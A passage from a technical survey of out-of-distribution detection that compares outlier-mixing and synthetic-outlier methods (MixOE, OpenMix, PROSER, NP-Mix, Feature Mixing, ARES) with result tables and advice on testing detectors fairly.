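This guarantee is weaker than "provably" in the title suggests. It covers an upper bound on the error, and the bound may stay the same. It also assumes that a blend of two outliers is an outlier. If a classifier is trained to recognize the digit 8 but not 1 or 5, a blend of a 1 and a 5 can look like an 8, and training on that blend as an outlier would lower the classifier's confidence on 8s.

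DiverseMix does not choose mixing ratios purely at random. It gives more weight to the outlier that the current network finds harder to reject:

1. Compute a score for each outlier in the batch, $S(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. A higher score means that the network treats the image more like known data.
2. Pair the outliers at random. For outliers $x_i$ and $x_j$, compute

$$s_i = \frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T} + e^{S(x_j)/T}}, \qquad s_j = 1 - s_i,$$

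where $T$ is a temperature.

3. Draw λ from Beta($s_i\alpha$, $s_j\alpha$) and form $\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$.
4. Train on the known images with their labels, and add a penalty that pushes the scores of known images above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and those of blended outliers below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{in}} - S(x)\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; S(\tilde x) - m_{\text{out}}\big)^2$$

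The average of λ is $s_i$. If the scores are 6 and 4 and $T = 1$, then $s_i = e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, so the first outlier makes up 88% of the blend on average. If the scores are equal, λ follows Beta(α/2, α/2), so the mixing is weaker than in ordinary mixup with the same α. The uniform label of outlier exposure can replace the penalty in step 4.

Yao and colleagues compared ways of mixing outliers on six far OOD sets. The figures are FPR95, the share of outliers that the detector accepts, in per cent:

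| Mixing of outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| CutMix | 5.76 | 15.95 |
| Mixup | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| DiverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

Random blending accounts for less than half of the gain, and pasting hardly changes the result. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the ratios by score, which the theory doesn't cover.

Yao and colleagues also found that variety matters more than quantity when collecting outliers. Detection stayed about the same when they used fewer outlier images but kept all 1,000 categories, and got much worse when they used the same number of images from fewer categories.

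The same paper contains the most important evidence against MixOE, shown as AUROC in the next table. In ImageNet-200, 200 ImageNet classes are known, and the other 800 served as training outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.906 | 0.731 | 0.828 | 0.888 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.983 | 0.949 | 0.869 | 0.905 |
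| MixOE | 0.972 | 0.929 | 0.834 | 0.906 |
| DiverseMix | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.914 |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure clearly beat MixOE on near OOD data, the opposite of what happened with birds and cars. The difference probably comes from the training outliers. For ImageNet-200, these were the other 800 ImageNet classes, which are the same kind of photographs as the known classes and often show closely related objects, so they already cover much of the region near the known classes. In the fine-grained tests, the filter had removed every related image, so only mixing could produce training examples in that region. The gap may also be somewhat exaggerated, because a rival method's developers have less reason to tune MixOE carefully.

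Whether to mix therefore depends on how close the available outliers are to the inputs the system should reject. An engineer can test this by leaving a few known classes out of training and using them as near-OOD validation data. If outlier exposure already detects these classes better than the plain network does, mixing the outliers with known images may add little. Validating on the outlier set alone is not enough, because it contains no near-OOD images.

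### Mixing logits instead of pixels

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the mixing to the network's output. Their method runs the known image and the outlier through the network separately and averages the logits:

$$\tilde z = \lambda\, z(x) + (1-\lambda)\, z(x_{\text{out}})$$

It then applies the MixOE loss to $\tilde z$ with the same label as before. A second term makes the network's output for the mixed image agree with the mixed logits:

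$$\big\lVert\, \tilde z - z(\tilde x)\, \big\rVert_2$$

The results at α = 1, the setting they emphasise, show that the second term is essential:

| Training | Birds AUROC | Birds accuracy (%) | Aircraft AUROC | Aircraft accuracy (%) | Butterflies AUROC | Butterflies accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 0.993 | 84.9 | 0.995 | 88.7 | 0.995 | 88.5 |
| MixOE with agreement term | 0.998 | 79.6 | 0.999 | 89.2 | 0.994 | 87.6 |
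| Mixed logits | 0.976 | 82.8 | 0.985 | 85.8 | 0.992 | 89.1 |
| Mixed logits with agreement term | 0.998 | 81.5 | 1.000 | 89.2 | 0.995 | 87.6 |

Without the agreement term, mixing logits did worse than MixOE on all three datasets. This makes sense because the network then processes only real known images and real outliers, not mixtures of the two. The agreement term brings the mixed images back, but adding it to ordinary MixOE worked about as well as adding it to mixed logits, so there is little evidence that mixing logits itself helps. On birds, the term also lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for MixOE and 1.3 points for mixed logits.

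Averaging logits is also a poor match for a label that changes in proportion to λ. Suppose the outlier's logits are all zero, and the true class of the known image leads the other 199 by a gap $g$. At λ = 0.5, the label makes the true class 201 times as likely as any other, so $0.5\,g = \ln 201$ and $g = 10.6$. At λ = 0.1, the ratio is 23, which gives $g = 31$. No single gap satisfies both, so the network can only fit both labels approximately.

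The AUROCs here are also surprisingly high. Shinohara and colleagues say the test images come from held-out classes of the same datasets, as in the MixOE experiment. But Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MixOE of about 0.80 on new bird species and 0.97 on far OOD images, compared with 0.993 here. The two tests probably differ in some important way, so their figures shouldn't be compared. Until someone explains the difference, this experiment is weak evidence about near OOD data.

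### Outliers and the classifier's own mistakes

A classifier should also have low confidence when it confuses two known classes, but outlier exposure makes it worse at this. Zhu and colleagues measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones on known test images. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions also kept 30.2% of wrong ones after plain training and 38.8% after outlier exposure. Outlier exposure had lowered the average confidence on correct predictions, which narrowed the gap between their confidence and that of wrong ones.

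Their method, OpenMix, adds a reject class to the $K$ known ones. It blends known images with outliers, as MixOE does, but gives the outlier's share of the label to the reject class:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\, e_{K+1}$$

Here $e_k$ is the label that assigns probability 1 to class $k$. With 200 known classes and λ = 0.5, the true class gets 0.5, the reject class gets 0.5 and the other 199 known classes get 0. After training, OpenMix uses only the known classes. It predicts the most likely one and takes that class's probability as the confidence.

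The researchers then tested the two parts of the method separately with a 110-layer ResNet. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones:

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.901 | 94.3 | 0.849 | 73.3 |
| Unmixed outliers, reject class | 0.912 | 94.0 | 0.855 | 71.4 |
| Mixed outliers, uniform label as in MixOE | 0.871 | 93.8 | 0.825 | 72.6 |
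| OpenMix | 0.921 | 95.0 | 0.858 | 75.8 |

The last two rows use the same kind of images and differ only in their labels. Spreading part of the label over all known classes acts like label smoothing, which also made wrong predictions harder to reject in the experiments by Xia and colleagues. A reject class avoids this because a mixture's label gives no probability to a wrong known class.

Strong mixing worked best. Zhu and colleagues used α = 10, which keeps most mixtures near half and half. At α = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.8%, below that of plain training. Blending with Gaussian noise also improved error detection, but less than blending with photographs did. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest corruptions, OpenMix raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.733 to 0.804.

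Blending is a safer default than pasting for OpenMix, although pasting did better in most of the MixOE tests. In OpenMix tests on three networks and two datasets, pasting gave a higher AUROC in four of six comparisons but lower accuracy in all six, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, blending let through fewer errors in five of the six.

OpenMix is not a substitute for outlier exposure for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. In the far OOD test on CIFAR-10 described at the start of this section, the detector accepted 39.7% of outliers with OpenMix, compared with 51.7% for plain training and 5.3% for outlier exposure. The six outlier sets in that test contained no near OOD data. A system that has to catch both its own mistakes and inputs from new classes needs a separate test for each, because a combined result can hide a loss on one of them.

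### Using outliers to improve accuracy

Outliers can also make a classifier more accurate. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) proposed outlier-augmented training for this purpose. Half of each batch is unmixed outliers with uniform labels. This gives the same loss as outlier exposure, but the network trains with it from the start.

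The idea is that a small training set contains misleading features. If most of its dogs happen to stand on grass, the network may learn that green texture means "dog". Outliers also contain green texture, and training on them with a uniform label should teach the network not to count that texture towards any class.

A two-class linear model shows how this works. Let the features of an outlier be $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and their weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. The uniform label is 0.5, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is

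$$\big(\sigma(w^\top z) - 0.5\big)\, z_k \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,(w^\top z)\, z_k,$$

where $\sigma$ turns the logit into a probability and the approximation holds for small logits. If the features are uncorrelated on outliers and average zero, this comes to $\tfrac{1}{4} w_k\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]$ on average. Training on outliers therefore shrinks every weight, and it shrinks the weight of a feature faster the more strongly that feature occurs in outliers. A feature found only in the known classes, such as the shape of a dog, keeps its weight. Lee and colleagues proved a related result for adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to fool it.

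They measured accuracy with different outlier sets and averaged five runs:

| Known data | Outliers | Accuracy without outliers (%) | Accuracy with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | Tiny Images | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | House numbers | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | Tiny Images | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | House numbers | 94.5 | 94.5 |
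| CIFAR-100, all images | Tiny Images | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 100 images | Other ImageNet classes | 37.9 | 42.2 |

Tiny Images is a large collection of small web photographs that resemble those in CIFAR. The gains are largest when known images are scarce and the outliers look similar to them. Outliers that look very different can lower accuracy. With computer-generated objects as outliers, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet images fell from 37.9% to 36.2%.

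Outlier exposure slightly lowered average accuracy in the MixOE experiments, which seems to contradict these results. But those networks started from ImageNet weights and were trained on outliers for only ten epochs, so they probably already relied less on misleading features. The drop with unmixed outliers also suggests that MixOE's gain in accuracy came from the mixing.

Rare classes have the same problem as small datasets. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenMix on versions of CIFAR in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. Adding OpenMix to an existing method for such data raised accuracy from 79.0% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.7% to 46.5% on CIFAR-100.

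The EAT method addresses rare classes more directly by pasting images from them onto outlier backgrounds. A class with only a few photographs may appear in only one or two settings, and the outliers supply many more. The result looks much like a pasted MixOE mixture, but EAT labels it entirely as the rare class to teach the network that the object stays the same when its surroundings change. MixOE would lower the label in proportion to the outlier's area, making the network less certain about a class it already recognizes poorly. Keeping the full label is safe only if the pasted patch shows the object. If the patch is mostly background, the network learns to predict the rare class when the object is absent.

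## Making synthetic outliers without an outlier set

A project with no auxiliary outlier set can make synthetic outliers by mixing known examples with one another. The mixtures can be the same as in ordinary mixup, with only the label changed. Ordinary mixup labels an equal mixture of a cat and a dog as half cat and half dog, while outlier synthesis treats it as "unknown", either by assigning it to an extra class beyond the $K$ known ones or by training the network to give a uniform prediction.

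### Two labels for the same mixture

Training on mixtures with their ordinary labels helps a system that must always choose a known class, because the network learns where to put the boundary between cats and dogs. If the system can reject inputs, the mixtures can be labelled "unknown" instead, provided the known classes form separate groups with a gap between them. A fox shares features with both cats and dogs, so a network may place it in that gap, where training on the "unknown" mixtures teaches it to reject inputs.

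The unknown label is wrong if another known class lies between the two being mixed. Suppose the classes are the early, middle and late stages of a disease. A mixture of early and late examples may look like the middle stage to the network, and training on it as an outlier would make the network reject middle-stage patients. This is manifold intrusion with a more severe labeling error, because the unknown label gives no probability to any known class.

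A network cannot fit both labels for the same mixtures, the same kind of conflict that arose between mixup and outlier exposure. An engineer who adds outlier synthesis to a recipe that already uses mixup should therefore also try it without ordinary mixup.

### Which mixtures to label as unknown

Outlier synthesis usually mixes images from different classes and keeps λ near one half, because a mixture of two cat images, or of 95% cat and 5% dog, is probably still an image of a cat.

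A one-dimensional example shows how much the distribution of λ matters. Suppose cats lie around −1 and dogs around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the synthetic outliers are mixtures of the two centres. Cats, dogs and outliers are equally common in training. If λ is uniform, the outliers spread evenly from −1 to +1, and the best classifier switches from "cat" to "unknown" 0.20 to the right of −1, which rejects about 2% of real cats. If λ follows Beta(10, 10), about 95% of mixing ratios lie between 0.29 and 0.71. The switch then happens 0.34 to the right of −1, and the classifier rejects only about 0.03% of cats.

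In code, with `y` holding class numbers and `head` the layers after the mixing point:

```
h     = features(x)
perm  = random_permutation(n)
keep  = y != y[perm]               # different classes only
lam   = beta_draw(alpha, alpha)    # alpha above 1
h_out = lam * h[keep] + (1 - lam) * h[perm][keep]
loss  = cross_entropy(head(h), y) + gamma * cross_entropy(head(h_out), unknown)
```

If `features` returns its input unchanged, this code mixes pixels.

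### Where the mixtures land

Every mixture of two examples lies on the line between them, so all mixtures lie in the convex hull of the known data, the set of all weighted averages of known examples. If a feature ranges from 0 to 3 in the known data, no mixture can have a value of 7 there. Mixtures can therefore stand only for inputs that fall between known classes. In the cat and dog example, no mixture lands at −5, so nothing in training stops the classifier from labelling an input there "cat".

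Mixed features are certain to stay within the convex hull of the known ones only at the layer where the mixing takes place. Suppose a later layer computes $\max(0, 1-|h|)$ from a hidden value $h$. Two examples with $h = -1$ and $h = 1$ both give 0, but their average, $h = 0$, gives 1. Mixing in an early or middle layer can therefore produce final features outside the hull, although the method does not control where they fall.

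Averaging also makes feature vectors shorter. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$,

$$\lVert \lambda a + (1-\lambda) b \rVert = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\cos\varphi}.$$

If the vectors are orthogonal and λ is 0.5, the mixture's length is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} = 0.707$. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.906. A detector could separate known examples from half-and-half mixtures by rejecting every vector shorter than 0.85, without learning anything about unfamiliar classes. It would then accept a real outlier whose vector has length 1. Averaging the pixels of two unrelated images also reduces their contrast by a factor of 0.707, which creates the same problem.

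A simple precaution is to rescale each mixture to the length of an ordinary feature vector, or all feature vectors to length 1, before the final layers. But the shortcut of relying on length could help if real outliers also have short feature vectors, so only a test on real outliers can show whether rescaling helps.

### Hidden-layer mixtures as placeholders

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, used mixtures to reserve room for classes that the network has not yet seen. Their method, PROSER, starts from a trained classifier and works as follows:

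1. Add five extra outputs to the classifier. The largest of them serves as the logit for "unknown".
2. Split each batch into two halves.
3. On the first half, train the network to give the right class the highest probability and "unknown" the second highest.
4. On the second half, mix pairs from different classes at a middle layer, with λ from Beta(2, 2), and label the mixtures "unknown".
5. After training, add a constant to the unknown logit so that the network accepts 95% of known validation images.

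Step 3 makes the unknown logit act as a threshold that varies with the input. If an image belongs to none of the known classes, none of their logits should be much higher than the unknown logit.

To compare settings, Zhou and colleagues trained on 15 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested with another 15 as unknowns. The table shows the macro F1 score in per cent, which averages over classes a measure that combines missed examples and false alarms:

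| α | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pixels | 62.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Mixing a hidden layer | 63.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

With hidden-layer mixing, the score rises steadily as λ moves towards one half. At α = 0.4, nearly half of the mixtures contain at least 90% of one example, compared with about 6% at α = 2. With pixel mixing, raising α above 1 makes little difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to manifold intrusion among the pixel mixtures, and add that a network can adjust its hidden features during training but not the pixels. They tried no α above 2, so a larger value might work better.

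PROSER also improved detection in five standard tests that hold out some classes as unknown. The table gives the AUROC:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Best earlier method | 0.935 | 0.831 | 0.915 | 0.913 | 0.647 |
| PROSER | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.693 |

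CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four CIFAR-10 classes as known data and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on known CIFAR-10 classes hardly changed, at 92.6% compared with 92.8% for the plain network. Zhou and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so some of the gap may come from better training. When they tested the mixtures and the extra outputs separately, each helped, and using both worked best.

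### Requests that a chatbot cannot handle

A banking chatbot may recognize 77 kinds of request, or intents, such as reporting a lost card. It should also detect when a customer asks for something else. Mixing features suits this task because sentences cannot be averaged directly.

In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the language model BERT. They made synthetic outliers by averaging the numbers for two sentences with different intents, and labelled the results "unknown". They also added real sentences from unrelated datasets, such as film reviews, so the full method does use outside data. They state that the synthetic outliers helped much more than the real ones.

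They drew λ uniformly between 0 and 1, and argued that mixtures close to one of the originals are the most useful because they force a tight boundary around each intent. PROSER's results suggest the opposite, but the two experiments differ in data, network and layer. The later *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) draws λ from a set range to get hard, medium and easy outliers.

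On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, Zhan and colleagues trained on a quarter of the intents and treated the rest as unknown. Their method was 88.4% accurate, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier one. But about 80% of the test sentences were unknown in this setting, so a system that always answered "unknown" would have been more accurate than every earlier method in the comparison. Macro F1, which would be low for such a system, rose from 67.7% to 80.7%. When three quarters of the intents were known, it rose only from 89.0% to 89.4%. The method therefore seems most useful when the training data covers only a small part of what people will ask.

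### Sampling from a fitted Gaussian instead

The main alternative to mixing is Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to *ARES* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025), VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of the training data, draws samples for each class and keeps the least likely ones as outliers.

Mixing assumes that the space between two classes is empty, while VOS assumes that each class forms a single rounded cloud. In the cat and dog example, VOS could put outliers at about −1.3 as well as −0.7, so it covers the outer side of each class, which mixing never reaches. But it covers only a narrow band around each class. If cats formed two separate clusters, a single Gaussian would include the gap between them as part of the cat class.

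VOS also needs a good estimate of how all features vary together. With 4,352 features, as in one of the tests below, the covariance matrix has about 9.5 million distinct entries. The smallest of these experiments have only a few thousand training clips, fewer than the number of features. The estimated distribution then has zero variance in some directions, so the method needs a correction before it can compute likelihoods.

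### NP-Mix: mixing neighbouring classes

Random pairs of classes can have a third class between them. Suppose five classes have their centres at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Mixing the classes at 1 and 3 in equal parts gives 2, the centre of another known class. NP-Mix, which Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MultiOOD*, avoids many such collisions by mixing only classes that are close together. They developed it for networks that recognize human actions from two inputs, a video and its optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. The steps are:

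1. Join the features of the video and the optical flow into one vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class to get its centre.
3. For each class, find the two classes with the nearest centres and pick one at random.
4. Take one example from each of the two classes and mix their vectors, with λ from Beta(10, 10).
5. Split the mixture back into its video and flow parts, and train the network to be uncertain about both.

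The rule doesn't remove all collisions. In the example, the classes nearest to 0 are 1 and 2, and mixing 0 with 2 in equal parts still gives 1.

NP-Mix works with Agree-to-Disagree (A2D), a training method by the same researchers. They had noticed that predictions from video and flow differ more on unknown actions than on known ones. On HMDB51, a set of film and web clips, the average distance between the two predictions was 1.42 for unknown actions and 0.63 for known ones. A2D widens this difference by training the two predictions to agree on the right class and disagree about the others.

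For synthetic outliers, the loss rewards both high entropy and disagreement, but two uniform predictions have the highest entropy and agree completely. The loss is lower if the video prediction spreads its probability over one half of the classes and the flow prediction over the other half, because this lowers entropy by 0.69 but raises disagreement by 1. The network therefore doesn't learn to make uniform predictions on outliers.

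Comparing NP-Mix with A2D alone shows what NP-Mix adds. The next table shows the average of four detection scores on HMDB51, with 25 actions treated as known and 26 as unknown. NPOS is a variant of VOS that builds outliers around known examples at the edge of the data instead of fitting a Gaussian to each class.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.879 | 41.7 |
| A2D alone | 0.891 | 36.2 |
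| A2D and VOS | 0.887 | 37.3 |
| A2D and NPOS | 0.882 | 41.4 |
| A2D and mixup of random classes | 0.885 | 39.5 |
| A2D and NP-Mix | 0.894 | 35.2 |

Dong and colleagues compare the outlier methods with plain training, which makes all of them look helpful. Compared with A2D alone, only NP-Mix improved detection, and only slightly. Mixing random classes made detection worse, as one would expect if some mixtures fall within known classes.

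The same pattern holds across ten detection scores in each of their four tests with held-out actions. A2D raised AUROC by about 0.025 on average. Adding NP-Mix raised it further in 28 of the 40 comparisons, by an average of 0.004. The largest average gain, 0.013, was on a set of kitchen videos with four known actions. With so few classes, the neighbour rule excludes only one of the three possible partners, so it can hardly explain that gain.

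### Feature Mixing: exchanging instead of averaging

*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Feature Mixing, which swaps feature values instead of averaging them. The method takes a single known example, picks $N$ random positions in its video features and $N$ in its flow features, and exchanges the numbers at those positions. The network then trains to be uncertain about the result.

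Suppose the video features are (4, 3), the flow features are (0, 1), and $N$ is 1. Swapping the first numbers gives (0, 3) and (4, 1). The joined vector still has the same four numbers, so its length is still 5.1. Feature Mixing therefore avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes. The mixed vector can also fall outside the convex hull of the known examples. If the first video feature is close to 4 in every known example, no average of those examples could have a 0 there.

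The number exchanged controls how far the outliers move. If both kinds of input have $d$ features, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the average of the first becomes

$$\Big(1 - \frac{N}{d}\Big)\mu_1 + \frac{N}{d}\,\mu_2,$$

and the second changes in the same way. At $N = 0$ the "outlier" is the original example, and labelling it unknown would do harm. Liu and colleagues proved that the outliers are less typical of the known data on average, and that each one moves by at most $\sqrt{2N}$ times the largest difference between a video feature and a flow feature. The first result concerns the average, so single outliers can still land among known examples, for instance when the exchanged numbers happen to be similar.

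They describe the move as small because $N$ is much smaller than $d$, but in their experiments it is not that small. For action recognition they used $N = 512$, which moves 1,024 of 4,352 numbers, or 24%. For road scenes they used $N = 10$, which moves 20 of 48 numbers, or 42%. On one road dataset, values of 8, 10 and 12 all gave an AUROC of about 0.91, so the exact value seems to matter little within that narrow range.

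The next table compares the methods on far OOD videos, with HMDB51 as the known data, and on road scenes, where the network labels each point of a laser scan with help from a camera:

| Source of outliers | Videos, FPR95 (%) | Videos, AUROC | SemanticKITTI, AUROC | nuScenes, AUROC | CARLA-OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.572 |
| Mixup | 24.7 | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.838 | 0.579 |
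| VOS | 29.4 | 0.933 | – | – | – |
| NP-Mix | 22.7 | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.849 | 0.885 |
| Feature Mixing | 20.0 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 0.930 |

For videos, the first row uses neither outliers nor A2D, so comparing against it overstates how much each method of making outliers helps. Mixup, NP-Mix and Feature Mixing have nearly equal AUROC on videos. The choice of method matters far more on road scenes, where random mixup barely improves on using no outliers.

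CARLA-OOD is the most convincing of the road tests because its unknown objects never appear in training, although it has only 245 scenes, all from a driving simulator. In the other two datasets, the unknown objects are vehicles, which do appear in the training scenes. The loss excludes them, but Liu and colleagues point out that the network may still learn something about them.

They also measured how long it takes to make the outliers:

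| Method | 2,048 outliers for videos (seconds) | 90,112 outliers for road scenes (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Feature Mixing | 0.058 | 0.013 |
| NP-Mix | 0.545 | 4.81 |
| VOS | 152 | 61.5 |

VOS was too slow to include in the road tests. NP-Mix is fast enough for classification, but nearly five seconds is a long time if every training step needs new outliers for every point in a scene.

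Feature Mixing also works with a single kind of input, by splitting its features into two halves and swapping values between them. On HMDB51 with video alone, this raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.844, compared with 0.836 for NP-Mix. A possible weakness is that features from different sources, such as video and flow, often differ in typical size. A network could then detect synthetic outliers from flow values that are the wrong size for video features, which would not help it detect real unknown actions. Rescaling both sets of features to the same range before the swap would reduce this risk.

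### ARES: moving beyond the known range

ARES tries to get past the convex hull by bringing in images that belong to no class. It has four stages:

1. Escape: blend each known image with a computer-generated fractal pattern, with λ from Beta(3, 3), and keep the image's label. The code may repeat the blending or add changes such as rotation, up to four times in all.
2. Expansion: compute the features of the blended images and mix them with one another, with λ from Beta(2, 2).
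3. Estimation: fit one Gaussian to all of these mixtures and keep the 128 least likely out of 10,000 as outliers.
4. Divergence: train the network to give the blended images and the outliers clearly different scores.

ARES does not make outliers from the known data alone, because it also uses fractal images, which are much easier to obtain than a clean collection of real outliers.

Jung and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, ARES accepted 8.6% of images from five far OOD sets, compared with 32.3% for VOS and 57.7% for the maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 38.1%, 71.6% and 83.9%. Part of the advantage comes from longer training, because ARES trained for 500 epochs and most of the other methods for 100. At 100 epochs, ARES accepted 13.5% on CIFAR-10, still well below VOS. The comparison includes no near OOD data.

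It is less clear that the synthetic outliers deserve the credit. Jung and colleagues removed one stage at a time and tested on a set of scene photographs:

| Version | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| All stages | 6.00 |
| Without Estimation | 6.75 |
| Without Expansion | 7.05 |
| Without Escape | 11.25 |

Mixing features contributes about one point, and the fractals contribute more than five. Without the fractals, ARES did worse than VOS, which accepted 8.4% of the same images. The fractal blends also replace the known images when the network learns to classify, so they act as ordinary augmentation too. The experiment doesn't include a network trained on fractal blends without outliers, which would separate the two effects.

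The third stage may also work against the second. Averaging pulls examples towards the centre of the data. If two examples are independent, mixing them in equal parts halves the expected squared distance from the centre, while a 90–10 mixture keeps 82% of it. Choosing the least likely mixtures under one central Gaussian therefore tends to select those that are barely mixed. This could be why removing either stage worsens the results so little.

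### Choosing between inputs and features

For classifying whole images, mixing in a hidden layer is a better starting point than mixing pixels. PROSER gained 6.6 points of macro F1 by moving the mixing from the pixels to a middle layer at α = 2. For text and multi-sensor systems, mixing features is usually the only practical choice, because mixing raw inputs would have to produce a sensible sentence or a camera image that matches the laser scan.

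Editing pixels works better when the goal is to detect a local defect. CutPaste, a 2021 method for inspecting manufactured parts, cuts a patch from a photograph of a flawless part and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph. The pasted patch serves as the defect, and the network learns to tell the altered photographs from the originals. This creates no label conflict, because a part with a piece of its surface in the wrong place is defective. The main risk is that the network learns to detect the patch's straight edges, which real scratches and stains don't have. Averaging whole images would be useless here because it blurs everything equally.

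Mixing features has its own drawbacks. People can't check the label of a mixed feature vector by looking at it, as they can with a mixed photograph. The features also have to be meaningful before mixing starts. PROSER begins with a trained classifier, and ARES trains for 200 epochs before it makes its first outlier.

A reasonable first attempt for an image classifier is therefore to train it normally, then fine-tune it with mixtures of different classes at a middle layer, using α = 2 and a small weight on the outlier loss (PROSER used 0.1). If accuracy drops on some known classes, the mixtures probably overlap with those classes, and the next thing to try is mixing only neighbouring classes. With two or more sensors, Feature Mixing is simpler and faster than NP-Mix and did at least as well in most of the tests.

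## Testing a detector and judging a claimed improvement

A reported improvement in OOD detection can come from the new method, but it can also come from easy outliers, a badly trained baseline, or settings chosen by looking at the test results. The steps below check for these other causes in order. Many examples come from OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used to run the same test on about 40 methods, and from the MixOE experiments, which have the same lead author.

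### Fix the known classes

The first step is to write down which inputs the system should accept, which is not always obvious. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class for cats, and Zhang and colleagues ask in the MixOE paper whether a classifier trained on it should accept a leopard as a kind of cat or reject it as something new. Their fine-grained datasets avoid this problem because a new bird species is clearly a new class when the known classes are species.

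The definition must also state whether images of known classes still count as known when they look different from the training images. For a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scored by maximum softmax probability, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.760. It fell to 0.608 when Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the known test data. A researcher who makes this choice after the experiment can pick whichever version favours the new method.

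Outlier sets need cleaning as well. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny-ImageNet and 1,305 from a collection of scenes because they overlap with the known classes. Suppose 10% of the test outliers really show known classes. Even an ideal detector ranks those no better than chance, so its AUROC cannot exceed

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

Looking through the outliers with the highest confidence usually reveals this problem.

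### Choose near and far outliers

A test needs both near and far OOD data, with separate results for each. In the MixOE experiments, outlier exposure greatly improved far OOD detection but slightly harmed near OOD detection. An average over all the outliers would have hidden the harm. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD v1.5 uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as near OOD data, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD data.

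Resizing left obvious artefacts in some popular outlier sets, which makes them trivial to detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude the resized versions of Tiny-ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN. Yun and colleagues found a large gain from CutMix in a test that used two versions of each collection, probably including the resized ones, so part of that gain may come from the artefacts. A detector that relies on the artefacts will score much higher on the resized images than on other images from the same collection.

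### Keep test outliers out of training and tuning

A method that trains on outliers needs three sets of outliers with no classes in common: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers shared classes. A detector could then learn to recognize those classes, which is ordinary classification. When this happens, the detector usually improves a lot on outlier sets that share classes with the training outliers and little on others.

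Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier fine-grained method for the same mistake. That method was trained on labelled ImageNet images and then tested with birds and dogs as outliers, although ImageNet contains both.

Leakage through tuning is harder to notice. Suppose a method has nine possible settings, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Picking the setting that scores best on the test outliers gives a measured AUROC of about 0.815 on average, but the chosen setting would still average 0.80 on new outliers.

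The MixOE experiments avoided this by tuning without the test outliers. The researchers tuned each method on one split of the classes and used the same settings on the other two. But they tried nine combinations of settings for MixOE and only three settings for outlier exposure. A fairer comparison would give each method about the same number of tries.

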